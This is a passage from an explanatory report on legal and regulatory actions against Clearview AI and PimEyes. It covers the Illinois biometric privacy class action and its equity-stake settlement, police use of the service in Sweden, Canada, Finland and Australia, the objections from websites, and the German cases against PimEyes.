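Her reasons are not very convincing when applied to Australians. The foreign regulators had ordered Clearview to erase the faces of their own countries' residents, and the class action was for people in the United States, so none of these proceedings would remove Australians' faces from the database. The earlier investigation had ended in an order, but she closed the matter without any public finding that Clearview had obeyed it. If scraping was becoming more common, that was arguably a reason to make an example of a company that had already lost its case.

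The practical case for stopping is better, because the commissioner would have had to go to the Federal Court of Australia to enforce the determination. Even if she had won, she would still have had to enforce an Australian order in New York. France, Italy and Greece had had no success with much larger claims. Her office could reasonably prefer to spend its money on pursuing companies with staff and bank accounts in Australia, though she could have said so more plainly.

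### Why Clearview gave up customers but not faces

Published accounts describe Clearview as serving customers worldwide except in the EU, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Canada and Australia. Clearview lost little by leaving these markets, because many of its users there were police officers on free trials and it could close an account in minutes without changing the product it sold to Americans.

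Ending collection is different, because it would make the product worse for the customers Clearview kept. A detective in Texas may be looking for a suspect who has lived in Toronto or Melbourne, and pays for a database that covers other countries. Excluding one small province would have little effect, but excluding every country that objected would leave many gaps, and Clearview would have to build and maintain filters for each one. It therefore resisted ending collection in Canada and Australia, and in London it argued, as Burt reported, that a deletion order could end its business.

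Clearview's withdrawal from a country still gives some protection to the people in its photographs. Someone in Vancouver is more likely to come to the attention of the local police than of police in Texas, so a wrong match by the local police is probably the greater danger. That danger ends when the local police lose access, even if the person's picture stays in the database. But Clearview can reopen an account as quickly as it closed one, and as long as it keeps collecting, its pictures of Canadians and Australians will be up to date if it returns.

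## The United States: lawsuits where the company has its assets

Americans who sue Clearview avoid the main obstacle to collecting the European fines, which is that American courts refuse to enforce foreign penalties. They can serve papers at its New York office, and a judgment from one state's courts is enforceable in the others. But by early December 2026, almost seven years after the first suit, nobody had received money from the main class action, largely because Clearview has too little to pay what the plaintiffs could claim. The lawsuits have done more to restrict who may use the database than to compensate people.

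### Written consent and a right to sue

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so plaintiffs have to find a state law that fits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), usually called BIPA, fits face search best. Before it passed, companies had chosen Chicago and other places in the state to test fingerprint payments in grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias. Lawmakers worried that a person can replace a stolen social security number but not a fingerprint.

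BIPA covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of the geometry of a hand or face. It expressly leaves out photographs. Clearview therefore does not break it by copying somebody's picture, and the case against the company depends on the face vector it computes afterwards. Before a private company collects such data, it must:

1. tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data;
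2. say in writing why, and for how long;
3. obtain the person's written release, for which an electronic signature is enough.

A company may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them, even with consent. It may share them only with consent or on a few other grounds, such as a court warrant. A grocery store can follow these rules because it can ask customers for consent at the till, but Clearview has no contact with the people in its photographs and no practical way to ask them.

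The act lets any "person aggrieved" sue, rather than leaving enforcement to a regulator. They can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent, $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally, or their actual loss if they can prove it was larger. The court can also award legal fees and issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. The fixed sums matter in a case like Clearview's because hardly anyone could say how much money they had lost by having their face vector stored on a server.

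BIPA leaves a large gap for Clearview because it exempts contractors while they are working for a state agency or local government. A search for the Chicago police may therefore well fall outside the law. The exemption does not mention federal agencies. Clearview was most exposed to BIPA claims over its sales to private businesses, most of which it made before 2022.

### One recovery per person

For a time it looked as if BIPA could bankrupt much larger companies than Clearview. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that a new claim arises each time a company scans somebody. Mondaq's *BIPA amendment precluding per scan recovery held retroactive* gives the example of one plaintiff, in a later case against a railway, who counted 1,500 scans:

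1,500 scans × $5,000 = $7.5 million

In August 2024, the state legislature amended the law so that repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, with at most one recovery. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, applied the new limit to lawsuits that were already pending. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the judges found the amendment changed only the remedy, not companies' duties. Under Illinois law, such changes apply to existing cases. The judges also stressed that damages under the act are discretionary, so a court may award less than the fixed sums.

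The railway plaintiff can now seek $5,000 in total for the 1,500 scans. Clearview's position is slightly less clear. The amended act allows only one recovery when a company repeatedly discloses the same person's data to the same recipient, so someone whose face turned up in searches by several customers might argue for several recoveries. The ruling also does not bind the Illinois state courts, some of which had reached the opposite conclusion.

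The amendment helps Clearview less than it helps an employer with a fingerprint clock, whose potential liability came from thousands of scans of a few hundred workers. Clearview's potential liability comes from the number of people scanned, which the new limit doesn't address.

### What Clearview gave up in Illinois

The first federal suit came on 22 January 2020, four days after *The New York Times* published its article. A judicial panel eventually sent eleven suits from four federal districts to one judge in Chicago, Sharon Johnson Coleman. According to her opinion for the Northern District of Illinois, *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2025), the plaintiffs asked her on 9 April 2021 to stop Clearview from holding, collecting, distributing or profiting from Illinois residents' biometric data while the case continued. On 4 June Clearview promised not to distribute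 those data to anyone.

That took eight weeks. The undertaking covered much less than the plaintiffs had asked for, because Clearview did not promise to stop collecting the data or to delete them. But it did affect the searches, and Clearview gave it to avoid an order from a court that could have punished it for disobeying.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued separately in an Illinois state court in May 2020. It asked for an injunction and no damages, so Clearview's lack of money was no obstacle to a deal. The two sides settled on 11 May 2022 on these main terms:

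- Clearview may never again give private companies or individuals access to its database, paid or free, anywhere in the country, unless it complies with BIPA.
- It may not give access to government employees acting outside their official duties.
- For five years it may not give access to Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, or to private entities in the state.
- Illinois residents may opt out by uploading a photograph of themselves, after which Clearview must block results that show them and stop collecting new pictures of them.

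The most important term Clearview accepted in the settlement is the nationwide ban on private customers. A judge might not have been able to impose it, because BIPA is an Illinois law and Coleman later found that it was not meant to operate outside the state. Clearview lost customers such as the department store Macy's but kept the police and federal agencies, which were already a large part of its business.

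The settlement's opt-out is weaker than BIPA's requirement that a company ask first, because each resident has to find out about Clearview, go to its website and send it another photograph. The ban on serving Illinois agencies should end in May 2027, when the state's police could become customers again.

Before the settlement, Clearview had argued that BIPA violated its freedom of speech. According to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, an entry in an academic database of AI lawsuits, the Illinois court held that the act survives "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law that restricts speech incidentally to serve an important public interest and restrict no more than it needs to. A California appeals court has also refused to throw out a suit that Clearview described as an attack on its speech. These rulings only partly weaken the free-speech objection that a European deletion order would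 face in an American court, because the European orders cover photographs as well as the face scans that BIPA regulates.

The California suit, filed in 2021, is based on the state's constitution and its privacy and consumer laws. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview’s US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reported in July 2025 that a jury trial was due to begin on 1 March 2027. It would be Clearview's first jury trial. Vermont's attorney general sued in March 2020 under the state's consumer protection law, and a judge let most of that case go ahead that September.

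Some states got a small concession from Clearview without suing. By March 2025 the company had extended its Illinois opt-out to eleven more states, including California, Colorado and Virginia, after they passed laws on biometric or personal data. According to the Hamilton ruling, it also stopped doing business in some other states for the same reason. Clearview offered the opt-outs because it could not easily ignore the laws of states where it has customers.

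### Claims worth more than the company

The plaintiffs in the class action wanted money as well as an injunction. They represented almost everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, with subclasses for Illinois, California, New York and Virginia. The Illinois subclass had the best claims because only BIPA was written for biometric data. The other three relied on older laws, such as those against using someone's picture for commercial gain, and no court had yet applied these laws to facial recognition in a final judgment. Everyone else had little more than a claim for unjust enrichment, the principle that a company should hand over profits it made unfairly at another's expense.

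Suppose that one million people in Illinois had won $1,000 each, the lower of BIPA's two sums:

1,000,000 × $1,000 = $1 billion

The parties valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024. At $1,000 per claimant, the judgment would have been more than four times that, and at $5,000 it would have been 22 times. At the lower rate, 225,000 successful claimants would have used up the company's entire value.

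Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof because it has too few assets for the winner to collect what the court awards. The plaintiffs would probably not have received even the $225 million, which was an estimate of the business's value while it was running. Much of that value would disappear if the business closed. Wayne Andersen, the retired judge who mediated the talks, said that Clearview could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. He doubted that it had enough money to get to the end of a trial.

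Some investors had lent Clearview money secured by its technology, as a mortgage is secured by a house, and they would also have been paid before the claimants. If a bankruptcy sale had raised $50 million, for example, and Clearview owed those investors $40 million, a million claimants would have shared the remaining $10 million, or $10 each, before any other debts were deducted.

Clearview had an interest in appearing poor, and it supplied the financial information that Andersen relied on. Andersen and the plaintiffs' lawyers examined that information, but Coleman did not look at the revenue statements herself, and the appeals court later told her to do so. The conclusion is still credible, because investment and government contracts had dried up during the litigation, and few start-ups could survive a billion-dollar judgment.

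### A stake in place of cash

The first settlement talks, in 2022, broke down because the plaintiffs insisted on a large cash payment. When the talks resumed in February 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a share of the company's value. They spent months arguing over the size of that share. If it was too large, new investors would stay away and the company might fail. They settled on 23%:

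23% × $225 million = $51.75 million

Clearview's settlement was in the same dollar range as earlier BIPA settlements. Facebook had paid $650 million, Google $100 million and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, $35 million. But it was far larger as a share of the company's value, since Facebook's payment was less than 1% of its market value.

Clearview would not have paid the $51.75 million straight away. The class would have received money in one of four ways:

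1. Clearview sells shares to the public for the first time.
2. Another company buys Clearview or merges with it.
3. A court-appointed settlement master, who looks after the class's interests, sells the right to the stake to an outside buyer.
4. The master demands cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the court approved the deal, no later than 30 September 2027.

The class's stake could also shrink, along with the founders' stakes, if Clearview issued new shares to investors. If a funding round gave new investors a fifth of the company, the class's 23% would fall to 18.4%.

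The lawyers would receive 39.1% of any money the settlement produced. At the January 2024 valuation, that is about $20.2 million, which leaves $31.5 million for the class. Each claimant from Illinois would receive ten shares, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia would receive five, and every other claimant would receive one. The settlement administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. The table assumes 100,000 claims and an invented split between the states.

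| Home state | Shares each | Claimants | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 10 | 40,000 | $543 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 5 | 30,000 | $272 |
| Any other | 1 | 30,000 | $54 |

An Illinois claimant would get about half of the $1,000 that BIPA sets for a negligent violation, and only if very few people claim. The administrator could not contact people individually, so it advertised online and estimated that it had reached 70% of American adults. At most about one adult in 2,000 was expected to claim. If a million people had claimed, the average payment would have been about $32.

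The revenue option was the only one that did not depend on finding a buyer or investors. For this option to match the $51.75 million, Clearview would have needed revenue of about $304 million in the two and a half years after the court approved the deal in March 2025, or about $120 million a year. With a hypothetical revenue of $20 million a year, the class would get about $8.6 million before lawyers' fees. The court did not establish which figure was closer to Clearview's actual revenue. Hoan Ton-That told a magazine in 2024 that annual revenue could reach one or two billion dollars within five or ten years, but he was promoting the company.

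None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the deal. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys had variously proposed taking an injunction and no damages, suing until Clearview went bankrupt, or pursuing its customers. The lead lawyers replaced all eight with four new representatives.

The proposal to bankrupt Clearview would have ended the business, but not necessarily the database. Creditors usually want to sell a bankrupt company's assets, and someone might have bought the index of 3 billion or more faces. Without a court order to erase them, the photographs could have passed to an owner that had made no promises to the ACLU.

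### Victims as shareholders

Sixteen class members objected to the settlement. One, identified in the opinion as Lee, wrote, "I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." Lee wanted the company to stop and did not want a fraction of its profits. Two others, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed to the Seventh Circuit with help from Public Citizen, a consumer group, and support from the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia.

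Weissman and Claypool's main moral objection was that the settlement tied the victims' compensation to the growth of the activity they had sued over. If immigration officers ran more searches, Clearview would be worth more, and so would the victims' stake. They quoted Margaret Schaack, who had criticised the deal in the *University of Chicago Law Review* in 2025 for "transforming victims into shareholders".

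The attorneys general objected that class members would give up their claims, might receive nothing and would get no new limit on what Clearview did with their faces. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), they said Clearview should at least have to let everyone in the country opt out if the court would not order an injunction.

At the hearing in January 2026, the judges pressed the objectors' lawyer for a fairer alternative, given that bankruptcy might leave the class with nothing (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*).

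In the ruling, Judge Hamilton wrote that the weight of the moral objection depended on the strength of the surrendered claims, and that those claims were untested. The objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current business clearly violated. He thought it was up to legislatures to decide whether that business should be legal, and that a court reviewing a settlement could ask only whether the terms were fair, reasonable and adequate.

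This answers the legal question well, but it does not remove the conflict of interest that Schaack described. A class member who wanted a larger payment would still have reason to hope that Clearview sold more searches. That conflict might have mattered little in practice, because class members would have had no vote in the company, and the settlement master could inspect its accounts and interview its managers but not direct them. But a regulator could hardly accept such a stake, because it would then profit from the conduct it was supposed to police.

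Losing their claims harmed class members more than any awkwardness about profits did. Hamilton read the release as apparently leaving them free to sue under laws passed later. That freedom could become valuable in New York, where the state senate passed a biometric privacy bill on 3 June 2026.

### The ruling of July 2026

The Seventh Circuit decided the appeal on 13 July 2026. It found nothing wrong in principle with paying the class through a stake in the company. The payment was uncertain, but so was collecting any judgment from a company that might go bankrupt, and the stake could gain value as well as lose it.

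The court also held that the settlement did not need an injunction. BIPA could not support a nationwide one, and the ACLU had already obtained much of what Illinois residents could hope for. The unjust enrichment claim was speculative, and state rules on such claims differ so much that a single nationwide order would be close to impossible. Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business model, so the class would have had to go to trial, which might have exhausted the company's money.

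The settlement failed because of how the parties divided the money. Every representative who approved it came from Illinois, California, New York or Virginia, and so stood to receive five or ten shares. Nobody in the negotiations represented only the people who would receive one share.

Their interests conflicted because the fund was fixed, so paying one group more meant paying another less. In the invented example above, giving people from the other states two shares instead of one would raise their payment from $54 to $103 and lower an Illinois claimant's from $543 to $517. A representative from Illinois had no reason to propose this, even though she also belonged to the nationwide class.

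Hamilton thought that Illinois residents probably deserved more because their claims were stronger, and that equal shares would have been unfair to them. He did not say that the ratio of ten to five to one was wrong, but the court could not tell whether any ratio was fair when the people who would get the smallest share had no representative or lawyer of their own. It therefore set aside the approval and sent the case back to Coleman.

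If the parties bring her a similar deal, she will have to examine Clearview's revenue and estimate what the 17% option is worth. She will also have to consider why the lead lawyers replaced all eight original representatives, which Hamilton called a potential "red flag". The parties may instead negotiate a very different deal or continue the lawsuit. Public Citizen, which represents the objectors, lists no step after the remand on its case page, *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation*, and there were no reports of a new settlement by early December 2026.

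The defect looks easy to repair by adding a representative and a lawyer for the nationwide class. The April 2026 limit on BIPA damages may slightly weaken the Illinois group's bargaining position, but that group could already claim far more than Clearview could pay. Clearview's finances are likely to matter more. If the company has grown since September 2023, the class has reason to seek better terms, possibly including some of the cash that Clearview said it could not afford.

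### A larger database and federal customers

Clearview kept collecting photographs throughout the litigation. The figures below come from different documents, but nearly all originate in the company's own statements.

| Date of claim | Images | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 3 billion | Northern District of Illinois |
| October 2021 | About 10 billion | Northern District of Illinois |
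| 2022 | More than 20 billion | British tribunal findings |
| 2023 | 30 billion | Australian tribunal findings |
| October 2025 | More than 60 billion | Austrian criminal complaint |
| 2026 | More than 70 billion | Company's own claim |

If these numbers are right, the database has grown more than twentyfold, and about three quarters of the growth came after the 2022 figure. The European deletion orders and the ACLU settlement did not stop the crawler. The numbers are less useful for estimating how many people are in the database, because one person may appear in hundreds of pictures and the same picture may be on many websites. Clearview also uses the figure to sell its service, so it has no reason to understate it.

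The company's finances seem to have improved since the mediator described them. It was valued at about $225 million in January 2024, compared with a press estimate of €130 million three years earlier, although the two figures rest on different evidence. In September 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, reportedly gave Clearview a contract worth up to $9.2 million. Customs and Border Protection gave it a $225,000 contract in February 2026. Cushing and Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt mentioned Clearview again in July 2026 among ICE's many surveillance purchases.

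Under the settlement that the appeals court set aside, the class could have claimed 17% of this revenue. Its share of the immigration contract would be about $1.6 million if the agency spent the full amount before the deadline. After lawyers' fees, that share would average less than $10 each for 100,000 claimants.

Both contracts are consistent with the ACLU settlement, which leaves Clearview free to sell to federal agencies. The class action was never likely to end those sales either. Even the attorneys general who wanted an injunction told Coleman they were not asking her to stop the police from using the database.

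## Police forces, platforms and other firms the company depends on

Clearview needs customers, pictures from other companies' websites, and phones and servers that other companies control. Many of these customers and suppliers have a local address where regulators could write to them, and some of the suppliers could act against Clearview on their own. Authorities in Sweden, Canada, Finland and Australia ruled against police in their own countries for using the service. American plaintiffs sued one customer, the department store chain Macy's. Several large websites told Clearview to stop copying their pictures, and Apple disabled Clearview's iPhone app.

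### Four police forces

The Canadian case is the best documented. In January 2020 Charlie Angus, a member of parliament, asked the federal authority to investigate whether the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, was using Clearview. He worried that police could use it to identify protesters. The RCMP told the authority on 29 January that it had not used Clearview. In February the press reported that someone had stolen Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP, and the force then admitted using the service.

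Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) describes what the investigators found. The RCMP had 19 accounts in five divisions, 17 of them free trials. In May 2020 it reported 78 uses, 45 of which were tests, but Clearview's records showed 521 searches:

521 − 78 = 443 searches, or 85% of the total, with no explanation

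The RCMP replied that one "use" could include several searches for the same person, such as photographs of a child at different ages. The unexplained share may therefore be smaller than 85%, but the force had not kept the records needed to show this. The RCMP had also said that it used Clearview mainly to find and rescue abused children, but only about 6% of the searches came from accounts labelled for identifying victims.

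Officers in the other three countries, Sweden, Finland and Australia, also started using Clearview without a proper privacy check. The Swedish authority, IMY, said that a few police employees had used it without permission (*Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*). In Finland, a police unit that investigates child sexual abuse decided on its own to try the service (EDPB's *Finnish SA*, 2021). The Finnish Ministry of Social Affairs and Health's *Testing of facial recognition software by NBI reported to Data Protection Ombudsman* links the trial to the unit's growing workload. Ten members of an Australian Federal Police centre against child exploitation opened trial accounts after other agencies told them about the tool, and nobody kept records of their access (iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI*). OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy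 governance* (2021) gives the Australian authority's findings, and Computer Weekly's *Swedish police fined for unlawful use of facial-recognition app* gives the Swedish dates.

| Police | Period of use | Main finding | What the authority did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Autumn 2019 to 3 March 2020 | Unlawful use of biometric data, no risk assessment | Fined the police SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000); ordered training, notice to the people searched for, and erasure where possible |
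| Canada | October 2019 to July 2020 | Collected data from a company that had gathered them unlawfully | Recommended training, tracking and advance checks of new technology |
| Finland | Early 2020 | No approval from the National Police Board, no check on how Clearview stored data | Reprimanded the board; ordered it to notify people and ask Clearview to erase the uploads |
| Australia | 2 November 2019 to 22 January 2020 | No privacy impact assessment | Ordered an independent review and training |

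All four forces had stopped using Clearview before these decisions, so the decisions could only affect what the police did next. The RCMP had refused to stop during the investigation. In March 2020 it limited its use of Clearview to child abuse cases and threats to life, and it stopped only when the company left Canada that July.

The RCMP rejected the finding against it but agreed to carry out the recommendations within 12 months, and had already set up a unit in March 2021 to vet new investigative technology. The Australian Federal Police restricted free software trials, but its officers later used other face search engines. iTnews' *Australian Federal Police officers using more online face search tools* reports that the force found about 41 people who had visited PimEyes or FaceCheck.ID, neither of which it had endorsed. Its chief operating officer said the force had been "surprised".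 Most of the visitors were only browsing or doing research, but three may have broken the force's guidelines by using the sites in investigations, on about ten occasions.

The Finnish authority ordered the police to ask Clearview to erase the uploaded pictures, which shows a limit of acting through a user. The police could comply by sending a letter, but neither they nor the authority could check whether Clearview erased the pictures.

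### Why regulators could reach the police

A police force can't move abroad to avoid its regulator. It has a public budget and a known address, it is subject to the country's data protection law, and its chiefs can discipline officers who ignore the rules. When the Swedish authority fined the police, it could deliver its decision within Sweden rather than through a consulate in New York. The fine was one eightieth the size of the French, Italian or Greek fine against Clearview, but the police had no obvious way to avoid paying it.

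Finding out who used the service was harder. The Swedish investigation began with press reports, and the RCMP corrected its denial only after someone stole Clearview's client list. The Finnish National Police Board learned of its own unit's trial from BuzzFeed News, more than a year later. Free trials produce no invoices that would alert managers, and the RCMP's technical experts did not know about their colleagues' accounts when the Canadian authority first asked. Regulators could act against these forces largely because someone had leaked or stolen information about Clearview's customers.

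### Must a customer check its supplier?

The Canadian authority based its decision on Clearview's conduct as well as the RCMP's. Under section 4 of the federal Privacy Act, a government body may collect personal information only if it relates directly to the body's programmes. The authority reasoned that a programme must be lawful, and that buying unlawfully collected data cannot be part of one. Otherwise the government could reward a company for breaking privacy laws.

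The RCMP answered that the act did not tell it to investigate its suppliers, and that it lacked the expertise to do so. It had relied on Clearview's assurance that the pictures were public. The force accepted that "apparent unlawfulness" might make a difference, but said there had been none. That defence was reasonable in October 2019, before any authority had examined Clearview, but it would be hard to make now. The authority also asked Parliament to write the duty to check suppliers into the act, which suggests it saw some doubt about whether the act already imposed one.

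The Australian decision is based on the lack of an assessment, so a police force could read it as a guide to using face search properly. Under the Canadian reasoning, though, the customer's paperwork would not make its use of face search lawful if the supplier had broken the law.

Aleid Wolfsen, the Dutch authority's chairman, similarly said in September 2024 that Clearview's violations made it illegal to use the service, and that Dutch organisations that did so "may therefore expect hefty fines", as Privacy Laws & Business reported. There may have been no Dutch users to fine, because Clearview's website said that it did not offer its technology in the EU, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024). But the warning could discourage a Dutch company from accepting a free trial if Clearview returned, and the authority could collect a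 fine from that company much more easily than from Clearview.

### Macy's, a customer with money

Private customers were more exposed to lawsuits. The first proposed class action against Macy's began on 5 August 2020 under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law (ABA Journal's *Macy's uses facial recognition software to identify customers on security cameras*). The plaintiffs later alleged that the chain had bought access to Clearview and run more than 6,000 searches to identify people in its shops' security footage (Law Street Media's *MDL Court Allows Most Claims Against Macy’s to Proceed*). They described Macy's as one of about 200 private customers that might be liable.

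Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman let most of the fifteen claims go ahead. Macy's then asked her to let an appeals court consider three questions early, including what it means to "profit" from someone's biometric data. She refused. According to Law Street Media's *N.D. Ill. Court Forecloses Macy’s Interlocutory Appeal in Clearview AI MDL*, she said she had not defined "profit" and had decided only that the plaintiffs' allegation was plausible.

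Suppose that each of the 6,000 searches had identified a different Illinois resident, and that each of them won BIPA's lower sum:

6,000 × $1,000 = $6 million

At the higher sum of $5,000, the total would be $30 million. A national department store chain could pay either amount, whereas the mediator in the class action thought Clearview could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions. A customer like Macy's also has far less reason than Clearview to fight for face search, which is one of many ways to deal with shoplifting.

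The claims against Macy's never went to trial. Three Macy's companies joined Clearview in the class settlement, and the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Preliminary Order of Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2024) records that all the defendants denied wrongdoing. The appeals court set aside approval of that settlement in July 2026, so the claims against Macy's are presumably open again. They can no longer drive away Clearview's private customers, because the company gave those up in its 2022 settlement with the ACLU, but they could still discourage retailers from using another face search engine.

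### Letters from the websites

Several companies whose websites Clearview copied objected. Twitter told Clearview in a January 2020 letter to delete everything it had taken, including data it had already passed to others. *YouTube, Venmo demand AI firm stop taking facial data from sites* (O'Brien, 2020) reports that YouTube, which Google owns, sent a letter on 4 February and that the payment service Venmo announced one the next day. Facebook made the same demand for its own site and Instagram, according to Engadget's *Facebook and Venmo demand Clearview AI stops scraping their data* (2020). By 8 February LinkedIn had also sent a demand (Axios, *Tech giants hammer facial recognition startup*, 2020).

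The platforms relied on their terms of service. YouTube's, for example, forbid users to collect data that can identify a person. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, replied that Clearview had a constitutional right to use public information, and its lawyer compared the company to Google's search engine. Google answered that most websites want to appear in its search results, as Engadget's *Google tells facial recognition startup Clearview AI to stop scraping photos* (2020) reports. That distinction is fair for website owners, but neither company asks the people in the pictures for permission.

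Biometric Update's *Clearview AI says its like Facebook, Twitter in new defense* reported that Clearview ignored the letters. No platform is known to have sued the company, and a lawsuit would have been risky. Techdirt's *Google Says Clearview's Site Scraping Is Wrong* pointed out at the time that scraping might be legal even where a website's terms forbid it, and that a lawsuit by Twitter could set a damaging precedent. In 2019 LinkedIn lost an appeal against an order that stopped it from blocking hiQ, a company that copied LinkedIn members' public profiles. Google would also have had to argue against scraping in court while its own search engine depended on it.

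Platforms could block Clearview's crawler without going to court, and Venmo said it already worked to limit and block scraping. But a scraper can spread its requests over many internet addresses so that they look like ordinary visits, and Clearview also got pictures from outside contractors. A website could do more by requiring a password to view photographs, since Clearview's crawler cannot reach password-protected pages. The website would then lose visitors who arrive through search engines, which is a serious drawback for a social network that wants to grow.

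The database kept growing after the letters, to about 50 billion images in August 2024 (Biometric Update's *Aussie privacy watchdog casts evil eye at Clearview, Auror for biometrics collection*). That total does not show where the new images came from, so one platform may have blocked Clearview without noticeably slowing the database's growth.

### Apple's suspension

Apple disabled Clearview's iPhone app by suspending its developer account, without a court order and before any data protection authority had made a finding against the company. Apple normally reviews iPhone apps before people can download them from its App Store, but it also runs a programme that lets companies install internal apps directly on their employees' phones. Clearview used this programme to give its app to customers. After BuzzFeed News asked about this in February 2020, Apple investigated, suspended the account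 and gave Clearview 14 days to respond.

The suspension probably did Clearview little harm. Customers could still search on a computer, and Cult of Mac noted that the Android app remained available. It is unclear how long the iPhone app was out of use. Ton-That said Clearview was working to comply with Apple's terms, though Will Strafach, the head of an iPhone security company, could not see how it would do so. An undated Clearview brochure offers police a "desktop or mobile application" but does not specify the type of phone.

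Apple had also objected only to how Clearview distributed its app. It had earlier punished Facebook and Google for breaking the same distribution rule with apps that monitored users' phones. A company could comply with that rule by distributing its app properly, without deleting any photographs.

The cloud company that stores Clearview's pictures may have had more power over it than Apple did, because every search depends on the database, whichever device a detective uses. None of the orders in the European, Canadian or Australian cases was addressed to that company. If the cloud company had closed the account, Clearview could have moved to another host or bought its own servers, but copying billions of pictures would have taken time and money.

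### Where the police want the service

Clearview can still be useful to police in a country it has left. Crikey, an Australian news site, found that the Australian Federal Police had given case material to an Interpol database of child abuse images. In July and August 2023, an American-led task force used Clearview on pictures from that database and identified one Australian victim, who had already been in contact with the police. Australian officers took part in the operation, although their force said it neither used Clearview nor asked others to do so on its behalf.

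Jake Goldenfein, a law lecturer in Melbourne, called this "arbitraging jurisdictions", meaning that police in one country benefit from a search that another allows. The earlier ruling still had some effect. In a briefing, Queensland police warned that giving an interview about the operation was risky and planned to leave out Clearview's name. But some Australian police cited the operation as a reason to allow such tools. Jon Rouse, a former manager at the federal police centre, complained that officers were "working with one arm tied behind their backs".

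His argument deserves weight because identifying an abused child may be the only way to stop the abuse. It is a better argument for a narrow exception for that purpose than for general access, and the RCMP's unexplained searches show why the exception would need good records.

Clearview does not need an exception in the United States, where it claimed 3,100 law enforcement clients, including the FBI, in March 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition app up to 20B images*. Federal immigration agencies have since bought more of its services. A Swedish fine or a Dutch warning does not bind these American agencies, whose payments help Clearview keep collecting pictures of people in Sweden and the Netherlands.

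## PimEyes and other face search engines

Clearview's rivals include PimEyes, a website that began as a hobby project in Poland and sells face search to anyone with a bank card. Smaller services do the same without revealing who runs them. Since February 2025, the EU has banned the method these companies use to build their databases, but nobody is known to have enforced the ban.

### A hobby project with 900 million faces

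Łukasz Kowalczyk and Denis Tatina, two graduates of Wrocław's university of technology, created PimEyes. In July 2020, *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*, by the journalists Laufer and Meineck, reported that anyone could upload a photograph for free, without registering, and see similar faces with the names of the websites where they appeared. Subscribers paid €16 to €23 a month and also got the links. Software developers could buy automated searches for about €1 each, or less than a cent each if they ran 100 million a month.

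The journalists tested PimEyes's automated service on 94 members of the German parliament. They took screenshots of the politicians speaking on television, often from the side, and shrank the faces to the size of stamps. In less than five minutes, the service returned more than 2,500 links, and in 93 cases it found other pictures of the right person.

Politicians are easy to find because many pictures of them are online. A banker in Frankfurt, whom the article calls Dylan, got only two results, but one was a forgotten snapshot from an LGBT party eight years earlier. Dylan was open about his sexuality at work but knew colleagues who were not. He asked PimEyes to remove the picture and received a confirmation, but the picture was still in the results days later.

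PimEyes said that people should search only for their own faces, though its founders had not always wanted that. The site had recently suggested looking up the Duchess of Sussex, subscribers could set alerts for 25 different faces, and a sister site called Catfished invited users to find out more about their "crush".

Selling face search to the public creates a different danger from selling it to the police, because a stalker can use it without supervision. The number of searches is also far higher. The blog post *Face search engine PimEyes blocks searches of children's faces* reports the PimEyes owner's figures of nearly three billion faces and about 118,000 searches a day. At that rate, PimEyes handles as many searches in nine minutes as British agencies ran on Clearview during their whole trial.

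### From Poland to Dubai

In 2020 PimEyes looked like a much easier target than Clearview. Its founders were known by name and lived in Poland, an EU country, so the Polish data protection authority could have led the case under the one-stop shop and collected a fine in its own country. Germany's federal commissioner said he would contact the Polish authority. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, noyb found a year later that the Polish authority did not have the case.

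By then the company had moved, at least on paper. In May 2021 its privacy policy named a firm in the Seychelles, and it later gave addresses in Belize and Dubai. Giorgi Gobronidze, a Georgian, had taken over as owner by 2022.

A website's operator can change its official address far more easily than Clearview could leave the United States, where its main customers are. But moving does not end liability for earlier breaches, and the Polish authority could still have examined what the founders did before they sold. In October 2023 noyb sent the Hamburg authority information from the Polish company register about an address PimEyes had used. No Polish decision has been reported.

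### Two German cases

Stefan Brink, then head of the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, opened proceedings against PimEyes on 26 May 2021. He gave the company four weeks to explain its legal basis for storing the data and how it prevented misuse, according to the press release announcing the proceedings, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021). Brink could act because PimEyes no longer named any establishment in the EU.

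PimEyes' answer was dated 1 November 2022, more than 17 months later. CEDPO's *Data Protection Weekly 51/2022* (2022), a newsletter for data protection officers, reports that the company said it used only public pictures, could not assign them to identifiable people, and therefore did not process personal data. Brink found this unsatisfactory and opened proceedings for a fine that December, but no fine has been reported since.

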